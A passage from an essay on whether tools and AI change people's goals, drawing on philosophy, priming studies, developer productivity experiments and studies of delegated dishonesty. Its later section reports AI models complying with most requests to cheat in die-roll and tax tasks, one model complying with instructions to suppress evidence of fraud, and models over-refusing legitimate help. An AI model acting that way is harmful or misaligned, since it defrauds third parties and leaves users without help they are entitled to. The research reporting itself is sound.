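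This is the best objection to the neutral view, because it implies that the harm would not have happened without the tool, even if tools leave preferences alone. Some of the British suicides by gas were probably deaths of this kind.

Latour goes further and argues that the goal itself can change. He imagines someone who wants revenge but cannot get it, perhaps because they are not strong enough, so they turn to a gun. They may carry on with their original aim, as the neutral view expects, or drift into doing what the gun is made for, as the opposite view expects. Most commonly, in Latour's view, a new goal appears that neither the person nor the gun had before. For example, someone who only wanted to injure may want to kill once they are holding a gun. Latour calls this change translation, and he attributes the act to a new agent, the "citizen-gun", made up of the person and the gun.

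Latour's example can be explained without a new agent. A person who wanted to injure and now wants to kill has changed their mind, and the gun is one of the causes. Only the person can weigh reasons or decide to put the gun down. Latour also gives no way to predict when the goal will change. He writes that the gun modifies its holder to a degree that depends on the holder's other associations, which is compatible with any outcome. The change he describes may well happen, but he doesn't show how often.

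In *Materializing Morality* (2006), the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies shape both what people perceive and what they do. A device makes some features of the world more noticeable and others less so. For example, an ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who have the scan then see the pregnancy partly as a medical matter and may face a decision about it. A device also invites some behaviour and inhibits other behaviour. Someone who buys a microwave only to prepare meals quickly can end up regularly eating instant meals alone.

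The ultrasound is a better example of goal change than the gun, because the information from a scan can lead parents to consider a question they had not been asking. An AI system's answer to a question about someone's health, finances or legal position could do the same.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, criticize Verbeek for making artefacts sound active when they are passive. A path through an Alpine valley influences where walkers go, but it has no intentions, and neither does a word processor. They think the people who design and sell a device are the active ones. They accept that technologies have important and often unforeseeable effects on people, and that a tool can affect whether an act is right or wrong. For example, pressing a button on a suitcase is morally different if the suitcase contains a bomb.

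They are right about paths and word processors, but their objection is about agency and responsibility. It doesn't refute Verbeek's claim about influence, and a study of intention needs to measure influence. The comparison with a path also fits chat assistants less well because, unlike a path, an assistant can propose a different goal in words.

### Do means bring goals to mind?

Psychologists James Shah and Arie Kruglanski tested part of this idea in *When Opportunity Knocks* (2003). In their experiments, bringing a means to mind also brought to mind the goal it serves. They called this bottom-up priming, because people usually start with a goal and then think of the means. Outside the lab, running shoes by the door might remind someone that they meant to get fit. The theory is that people store goals and means in a linked network, much like the one researchers use to explain weapon priming.

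If the effect is real, a tool can affect which of their goals a person pursues today. But the link has to exist already, so running shoes cannot remind someone of a goal they have never connected with running. Thinking of a goal also falls well short of intending to achieve it. The finding therefore supports noticing and activation, but gives little support to the idea that tools create new wishes.

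The evidence is mixed on whether primes, which are words or images that people come across incidentally, change behaviour. *Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023) pooled 351 studies that measured what people did after a prime and found a moderate average effect (*d* = 0.37). The effect was similar for primes that named a behaviour, such as "go", and those that did not, such as "church", and it held up under two kinds of adjustment for publication bias. Primes that named a behaviour had less effect when people had less reason to value that behaviour. This suggests that people are more likely to act on such a prime if they already care about what it brings to mind.

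Direct replications have been much less encouraging. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive", supposedly because the words gave them the goal of performing well. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2013, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either. A 2018 study by 23 laboratories tested an older claim that people do better at trivia after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Among 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14 percentage points, compared with about 13 in the original study.

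The pooled literature on priming shows a moderate effect, while the replications show approximately none. The replications deserve more weight on the effects they tested, because the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and reported the result whatever it was. Adjustments for publication bias mainly address studies missing from the literature, and may not correct for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. However, none of these replications tested whether means bring goals to mind. That effect could be real even if many other priming effects are not, but it needs a large replication.

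In another experiment, *Subjective affective experience under threat is shaped by environmental affordances*, Qi, Nielson and colleagues (2024) showed 250 Americans ten-second clips from horror films. After each clip, participants read what the threatened character had to hand and whether the escape route was open. They then chose to fight or escape in the imagined situation, and rated their own anger and fear. They chose to fight in 42% of trials when a weapon was available and in 17% when the only tool was unsuitable for fighting. The researchers had preregistered this prediction.

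This is a large change in behaviour, but the goal stayed the same. The instructions were to choose whatever gave the character the best chance of survival, and a shovel makes fighting a better way to survive.

The anger ratings are more relevant to what people want. On a scale from 1 to 10, anger averaged 4.59 with a weapon and 3.71 without one. The difference appeared only when people had chosen to fight, where the averages were 5.24 and 3.69. Perhaps having a weapon turned fear into anger. But participants decided when to fight, so the scenes they fought in with a weapon may have differed from those they fought in without one. They also saw both conditions many times and could easily have guessed what the researchers expected.

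### Judging the person who holds the knife

Affordances also affect what observers think other people intend. Moser, Ellks and colleagues (2025), in *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*, showed 476 Americans a picture of a man and told them he enjoyed cooking. Half saw him holding a kitchen knife, while the rest saw him empty-handed beside a separate picture of the knife. Participants then rated his current emotions and his general character.

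The man with the knife seemed angrier at that moment (4.36 against 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 9, *d* = 0.34), more prone to anger in general (*d* = 0.20) and more unpleasant (*d* = 0.41). Moser and colleagues explain this with error management theory, which holds that people lean towards the less harmful mistake when they are unsure. Wrongly suspecting a cook does little harm, but missing the anger of someone with a knife could be fatal.

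The study repeated part of a 2014 experiment with 264 participants, and only some of the earlier results held up. Moser and colleagues made six predictions about the man, and three failed because the knife had no reliable effect on how fearful, easily disgusted or dishonest he seemed. They also predicted that people would think worse of his friend, but found no sign of this. FORRT's *If looks could kill*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

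The pictures also differed in pose. The armed man held his arm out to the side, while the unarmed man's arm hung down. Moser and colleagues point out that the 2014 experiment used the same pose with harmless objects, such as a spatula, and still found a difference. That is a fair answer, though it relies on the smaller study.

The cook's intentions were the same in both pictures, yet people inferred hostility from what he was able to do. Anyone investigating AI misuse could make the same mistake. Someone who learns that Owen's AI can destroy a database and then reads his chat log may see malice in an ambiguous question about backups. As a precaution, some reviewers could judge what a user wanted without knowing what the system could do.

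### What would count against the theory?

Affordance theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If Owen wrecks the stock records, a theorist can say that the AI encouraged sabotage. If he uses it to write a job application, the theorist can say that it encouraged that, and if he closes the window, that it allowed him to do nothing. Verbeek accepts that a device's influence depends on its context. He notes that inventors developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, and that it went on to change how everyone keeps in touch. This is true, but it means that the inventors could not have used the theory to predict the telephone's effects.

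Two other philosophers, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, hold that artefacts matter morally because they change which actions are available and attractive. Peterson and Spahn raise a related objection, that storms and volcanoes do this too. A faster yacht improves the options of someone sailing from Syracuse to Athens, and a new volcanic island on the route would also change them.

The theory becomes testable when someone says in advance which action an object favours. A speed bump should slow cars at the bump, and if it doesn't, the prediction was wrong. It is much harder to make such a prediction about a chat assistant, because the assistant makes thousands of actions easier at once, including conflicting ones such as writing a threatening letter and writing an apology.

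Work on goals and means gives another reason to doubt that a general-purpose tool suggests any particular goal. In *The Dilution Model* (2007), Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski argued that the more goals a means serves, the weaker its link to each. If so, a lock pick should bring burglary to mind more readily than an AI system does, even if the AI could help a burglar more.

Specific features of an assistant are easier to test. Researchers could ask people what they hope to do in the coming month, then randomly assign them an empty text box or one with suggested projects. If suggestions create goals, people who see them should be more likely to take up those projects, even if they had not mentioned anything similar beforehand. Some should also continue those projects after the suggestions disappear.

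## Do people take on more ambitious work when they have AI?

Some of the most useful evidence on this question came by accident from an experiment on software developers. The AI research nonprofit METR (2026) wanted to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In an earlier study, from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing across 143 code repositories. Each developer described a task they intended to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developer recorded how long it took.

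The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR does not trust either figure, because the developers had become selective about which tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

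### The tasks that developers withheld

If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a study will make AI look less useful than it is. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so doing all ten with AI would take 68 hours instead of 100, a saving of 32%. But she knows that METR will forbid AI on about half of the tasks she submits, so she holds back the four that would each take eight hours longer without it. METR randomly allows or forbids AI on the other six and correctly finds no saving on them, but its result leaves out the four tasks where AI would have saved her time.

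One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part, and they were probably among those who expected the most from AI. Some participants didn't finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the average time measured without AI was too short, which would also make the measured speed-up too small.

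METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% under the assumption that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This is a rough guess, since nobody timed the missing tasks.

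The withheld tasks are also evidence about what people intend, because developers were willing to do them only with AI, even at $50 an hour. The unfinished tasks are better evidence, because METR took the AI away at random after developers had said they meant to do the task. Someone whose intention did not depend on the AI would have carried on by hand, but some developers did not, as activation predicts.

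There are other explanations, though. The same developers may have been willing to do many of these tasks by hand in 2022. One compared working without AI to walking across the city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone who now refuses to walk may have made the same trip on foot before Uber existed. Other developers may have saved tasks to do with AI later, outside the study, which would change only the timing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, so developers had less reason to put up with tedious work.

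The experiment shows that AI affected which tasks people chose, but not that it changed what they were trying to achieve with their projects. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks, ones that suited AI's strengths. That is more direct evidence, but METR does not report how many said so.

### What the new tasks are worth

If people choose different tasks once they have AI, the time saved on those tasks is a poor measure of what they gain. In a later note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

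We can calculate her gain in three ways. Her old workload took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%. Her new workload takes eight hours and would have taken twelve before, a gain of 50%. The third measure is the gain in the value of her work, which depends on how she values documents and pull requests. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

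The gain in value falls between the gains measured on the old and new workloads whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The old-workload measure leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The new-workload measure counts savings of hours that people would never have spent without AI. The gap between the measures widens as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old workload, 200% on the new workload and 124% in value. METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it faster, and gets far less value from it than the hours saved would suggest.

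*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) formalises the argument. In its model, a person with a fixed amount of time chooses how many of each task to do to maximise a fixed measure of value. AI changes how long tasks take but not what the person values. Every new task is therefore a case of activation, as with Iris and the high-speed train, because the model cannot represent someone who comes to value something new.

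METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to see whether people take on "Cadillac tasks", low-value work that they add because AI makes it quick. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. We would expect such a gap if people were adding Cadillac tasks. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project and would once have taken far longer. METR had expected a larger gap. In its early 2025 experiment, people did not seem to change their tasks in response to having AI.

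These numbers depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI, and such guesses have been poor in the past. In the early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey replied. METR also checked the public work of two respondents who had claimed enormous gains and was confident that both were exaggerating.

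### Work that would not otherwise have happened

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this comes to roughly 16% of everything they did, if we can multiply the two averages.

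The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, defined this as work "no one would have done" if Claude had not. This strict definition excludes anything an engineer took over from a colleague. But respondents had to choose from bands 20 percentage points wide, and the lowest was 0–20%, so nobody could answer "none". The average also depends on what number Anthropic assigned to each band.

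The examples mostly sound like existing wishes that had become feasible. Staff mentioned documentation, tests, dashboards and what they called "papercuts", the small annoyances that nobody gets around to fixing. Anthropic's usage logs support this, with papercuts making up 8.6% of the tasks given to its coding agent, Claude Code. An engineer who has wanted to tidy up badly organised code for a year does not gain a new goal when she finally does it. One interviewee said they were willing to tackle many more problems because Claude had lowered the energy needed to start. Another persisted with tasks they would previously have given up on immediately, as Ajzen's theory predicts for someone whose confidence has grown.

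There is less evidence that people become more ambitious. One senior engineer thought the tools were making junior engineers "more bold with the types of projects they will take on". That could mean they are aiming for bigger projects, but it is one person's impression of other people. The survey was not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that sells the product, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

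Anthropic's more recent figures are much larger but less informative about goals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, though he estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Neither figure shows how much of the extra work people had already wanted to do.

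Fieldwork at another company shows more clearly how people come to take on new work. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye describe how they studied an American technology firm with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The firm paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

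Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People across the firm attempted work that they would previously have outsourced, deferred or avoided. A manager who now builds a prototype she would have outsourced to an engineer has the same goal but a new means, so AI has enabled her. Someone who does a job they had deferred for months may have been enabled or activated, depending on whether they would ever have done it otherwise. Work that a person had avoided entirely is the most likely to reflect activation, and possibly goal change if they had never wanted to do it.

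Employees told Ranganathan and Ye that they were "just trying things" with AI. This closely matches Bratman's observation that people can try to do something without intending to do it. Together, these attempts broadened the employees' jobs, though no one had decided to broaden them. Engineers ended up coaching colleagues who were coding with AI and finishing their partly complete pull requests, so part of what looked like new ambition in other departments created extra work for the engineers.

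Later, the pressure may have come more from colleagues than from the tool. As people worked faster, expectations rose, and many employees said they felt more pressure than before they used AI. In Ajzen's terms, the subjective norm had changed along with perceived control. The study covered one firm and had no comparison group. Ye also told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that the interviewers asked people what they now attempted that they would not have before, a question that invites them to think of examples.

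### More starts than finishes

People can start more things without finishing more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this using data from more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They identified when each developer first used an AI coding tool, then compared the developer's later activity with that of a similar developer one year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the increases in activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for other people to use.

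| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer | Agent working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Developers with all three tools made nearly three times as many commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out less than a third more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready, and they do this no faster than before. The pattern implies that AI output and human effort must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, so extra code is of little use without more reviewing.

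The last two rows matter most for our question. The number of projects rose more than the number of releases, which suggests that people began or joined more things than they completed. Delay may explain some of the difference, because releases rose gradually in the months after adoption and some projects would have come out later. Many worthwhile contributions, such as fixing a bug in someone else's program, also never lead to a release of one's own. Still, counting commits or lines of code would greatly exaggerate how much more people achieve.

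The developers chose when to adopt AI, so selection is a problem here, as it was with gun owners and nuclear states. Someone who has just decided to build something big may install an AI tool to help. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at people who adopted coding tools without AI. Those who bought GitHub's paid subscription showed a brief spike in commits and no lasting change. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Even if all of that 23% came from people who already had a new project in mind, it is far below the 109% increase for agents working alongside the developer, so most of the increase in activity probably comes from AI. The check is less reassuring for projects and releases, where the effects of AI are much smaller.

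The effects were also proportionally largest among the least active developers. With an agent working alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. But the least active quarter had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one, while the most active quarter gained about thirteen. The study left out anyone with no activity before adopting the tool, so its results don't include true newcomers.

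### First-time makers

App store counts include newcomers' apps along with everyone else's. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on the Apple App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. A long decline in new apps on Google's app store partly reversed, but there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

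Although more apps were released, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The number of apps that found a small audience may still have risen, because there were more new apps. If the number of new apps doubled, for example, while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen by a third. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

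These figures count products, so one experienced developer who publishes ten apps looks the same as ten beginners who publish one each. Few ratings also don't show that a maker failed at what they set out to do, since some people build apps for their family or for fun.

The largest source on individual newcomers is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which draws on open-ended interviews with Claude users. Among those who described an effect on their productivity, 48% mentioned wider scope (being able to do new kinds of things) and 40% mentioned speed. A delivery driver was using Claude to start an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app. Another user wrote, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer."

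These people are probably entrants in the harmless sense, since few delivery drivers would otherwise have programmed an online shop. We don't know whether AI gave them the goal, because nobody recorded what they wanted beforehand. The driver may have wanted a business for years, which would make this activation, or may have thought of it only after seeing what Claude could do. We also don't know whether the shop ever opened.

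The percentages are weak evidence about people in general. The respondents were users of personal Claude accounts who chose to take part, so the survey leaves out people who tried Claude, found it useless and stopped using it. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the answers, and counted only what people happened to mention. Still, the survey shows that thousands of users say AI gives them new abilities, which is what perceived control consists of.

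### Narrower aims in science

Making some work easier can also draw people away from other work. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024, later published in Nature) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%.

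Individual scientists may have become more ambitious despite this narrowing. If a chemist and a biologist both move from an obscure problem to a popular one that AI can help with, each may be attempting something harder than before, even though together they cover a narrower range of problems. The study suggests that AI has mostly helped analyse existing data, which would give scientists good reason to move towards data-rich subjects. The narrowing would then be a result of activation, because the problems that became feasible are closely related.

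Selection could produce the same pattern. Scientists who take up AI may already work on crowded, data-rich topics, and ambitious scientists may adopt new methods sooner, which would explain some of their extra papers and citations. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most appeared before anyone had a chat assistant. The study is better evidence about specialised machine learning than about the general-purpose assistants in the workplace studies.

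AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had the opposite effect, moving scientists towards proteins that had received less attention. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. This comparison is less open to selection bias because it looks at how the same change affected different proteins, rather than comparing scientists who like AI with scientists who don't.

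The two results are compatible if scientists go wherever a tool makes progress easier. Most AI methods need a lot of data, which favours well-studied subjects, but AlphaFold supplied structures where they had been missing. A biologist who was already curious about a neglected protein could now pursue that interest. Others may have become curious only after seeing the predicted structure, and we cannot tell these cases apart by counting papers. However, Hill and Stein found no sign that early-stage drug development had begun to target these proteins.

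## Do people cheat more when an AI can do the cheating?

The programmers and scientists who changed projects mostly took up work that AI had made easier. People don't need AI's help to lie for money, so lying is a good test of whether they behave worse when a tool makes them feel less responsible.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, published in Nature as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a press release of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

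### Four ways to report a die roll

Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and could report any number from 1 to 6 for each. They were paid the reported number in cents, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program report for them. There were three ways to instruct the program.

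| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

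In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. People who used it were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study.

The dial figure includes everyone who chose a setting short of full accuracy, whether they cheated by one notch or as much as the dial allowed. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead, and between a third and a half of the people with the dial cheated as much as they could.

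### Why a vague instruction might help

Köbis and colleagues think delegation reduces the discomfort cheaters feel at seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who rolls a 1 and reports a 6 knows they have lied, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they only set a priority, and leave the program to work out how to meet it.

This explains why people cheated more as the instructions became vaguer, but not why honesty also fell, from 95% to 75%, among people who had to write out the rules. A rule like "If I roll a 1, report a 6" is as explicit as lying in person, and the researchers had not expected the drop. They also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern. The evidence that using an AI makes cheating feel less wrong therefore comes only from how people behaved.

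The programs may also have given people the idea of cheating. A form that asks what to report for each roll makes it obvious that the report need not match the roll, and a dial with "maximize profit" at one end may even lead people to think the experimenter doesn't mind. Part of the effect would then come from people noticing that they could cheat, and part would be a demand effect. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the dial from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still present profit as a legitimate choice. A better check would be to tell people who report for themselves, just as plainly, that they can enter any number they like.

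### Instructions in ordinary language

The third study is closer to everyday use because people usually instruct AI systems in words. Each of 390 participants reported die rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for an AI agent, in random order. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial.

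Participants did not reliably request more cheating from the AI than from the human helper. If delegating eased their conscience, a human helper seems to have eased it about as much as the AI did.

The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied with requests to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents and offered them a bonus for following instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, while the AI model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In further tests, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time.

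This gap would increase cheating even if nobody's intentions changed. If 10 in every 100 people who delegate a task ask for full cheating, then at the rates above, human agents would carry out about four of those requests and GPT-4 about nine. All of the additional cheating would come from enabling people who already intended to cheat.

The fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Cheating therefore took money from a charity that most of them strongly supported. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents 82.9%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and outside readers could not detect it from the instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would still matter across a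 whole tax system. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 61%.

The researchers also tried adding warnings. The most effective approach was to tell the model, at the end of the user's message, that it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". General reminders about honesty did much less, except with GPT-4. A developer who relied on specific warnings would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

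### How newer models respond

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Among newer models, compliance seems to depend on the developer at least as much as on the release date. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether a company's AI agent would follow instructions to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied nine times out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had carried out nearly all the requests to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to cover up a violent crime is evidently a poor predictor of how it will respond to requests for petty dishonesty.

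Newer models can also refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models gave usable advice in only 24.6% of 19,430 tests, compared with 4.2% of cases where the rule should be followed.

These results suggest that many current models would refuse an openly dishonest request more often than GPT-4 did. They are weaker evidence about vague requests, such as asking an agent to get the best possible result, because such requests don't mention breaking a rule and so give the model nothing obvious to refuse. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Köbis experiments with 2026 models.

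### A new intention, or a cheaper way to act on an old one?

Everyone in the die-roll experiments could cheat, and presumably most would have liked a few more cents. About 5% cheated when they reported for themselves, and about 85% cheated with the dial. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, roughly 80 in every 100 people cheated only because they had the dial, which makes them entrants on a very small scale. They already wanted the money, so this looks like activation rather than goal change, with the dial making cheating feel less wrong.

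It is less clear that these people formed an intention to cheat. In Bratman's terms, a participant who writes a rule for reporting false sixes has clearly chosen both the end and the step towards it, while one who turns a dial has chosen only the end and can avoid thinking about the step. The dial may therefore let people cause a lie without quite deciding to tell one. If so, many of them should stop cheating when they have to spell out what they want, which fits the much lower rate of cheating with written instructions.

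In the second study, about half of the participants delegated, whichever program they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the program had a dial. That should have happened if people had arrived intending to cheat and wanted a way to feel better about it, so most of those who cheated with the dial probably didn't delegate for that reason.

There is also little evidence that people came to prefer delegating their cheating. After trying all three methods in the later studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves next time. In a supplementary study, however, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. So when people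 can see that a tool will cheat, some choose it for that reason.

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. But other researchers have found that cheating in die-roll tasks predicts fare-dodging and misconduct at school, so these findings probably apply to other minor dishonesty. The results are weak evidence about crimes that most people would find repugnant even if they could have an AI commit them on vague instructions.

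### Do other people excuse the delegator?

The available evidence suggests that people generally do not find a selfish act more acceptable when an AI carries it out. If they did, delegation would also change the subjective norm in Ajzen's theory.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 British adults to rate how appropriate each of eleven possible splits of £10 between two people was. In one version a person chose the split, and in the other that person had delegated the choice to an AI model. The researchers paid participants for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own opinion. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate in both versions. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when the AI chose them, and the drop in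 ratings was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones.

Others may also punish people who use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group counted small pictures in a grid for a bonus, and some of them could look up an AI model's answers. The experiment allowed this, so it was not cheating. A second group of 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy the first group's bonuses. They gained nothing by doing so, but on average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI for every task. Some people destroy money in such games without any grievance, so disapproval of AI may not explain the whole figure.

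So if people feel better delegating a lie, it's probably because of how they see themselves rather than because they expect others to forgive them. But neither experiment involved lying, and Niszczota and Antoniou asked about the AI's decision, not about the character of the person who delegated it.

Niszczota and Grützner also found that people who said they had not used the AI lost more money than people who had visibly not used it, evidently because participants suspected them of lying. Anyone who expects punishment for admitting AI use has a reason to hide it, which is a problem for surveys that ask students whether they cheat with AI.

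### When options change but preferences do not

Behaviour can also change while everyone's preferences and moral costs stay the same, as with Iris and the high-speed train. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model, and explicitly contrasts the model with Köbis and colleagues' explanation.

Two strangers each choose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other ("defect"). Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Selfish people always defect. Conditional cooperators get an additional benefit *b* from mutual cooperation, large enough that they prefer to cooperate with someone who will do the same. They cooperate only if they think the chance that the other person will cooperate is at least

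κ = (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

Suppose *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *b* = 3, so that κ is one half. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, a stranger is too likely to be selfish, and everyone defects. Now suppose people can act through an AI that can only cooperate, and that the other side can see which AI they are using. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with this AI knows that cooperation will be returned, and so cooperates. Some people who never cooperated before now do, because the AI has activated a wish they already had by changing what they can expect from others.

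Ao and Wu then consider the long run, assuming that the types who earn more become more common. Selfish people earn more because they can exploit anyone whose AI is unable to defect, so conditional cooperators dwindle until nobody uses the restricted AI. The population becomes more selfish without any individual changing their mind.

The model contains no data, and its result depends on its assumptions. For example, the selfish may lose their advantage if people can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks the restricted AI. But the model shows how surveys of intentions can mislead. Researchers who survey different people each year could find that average preferences have shifted and conclude that AI changes what people want, when only the mix of people has changed.

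### Cheating at school before and after ChatGPT

Schools provide a test on a much larger scale, because millions of students gained a tool for cheating at about the same time, in late 2022. Cheating was already common before then. *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (Sarat, 2026) cites research reported in 2020 on 70,000 American high school students, in which 64% admitted cheating on a test and 58% admitted plagiarism.

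*What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reports that 60% to 70% of students in Stanford researchers' surveys had long said they cheated in some way during the previous month, and that the figure was about the same in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford, reports that when the same high schools were compared before and after the release, overall cheating stayed fairly stable but some types became more or less common.

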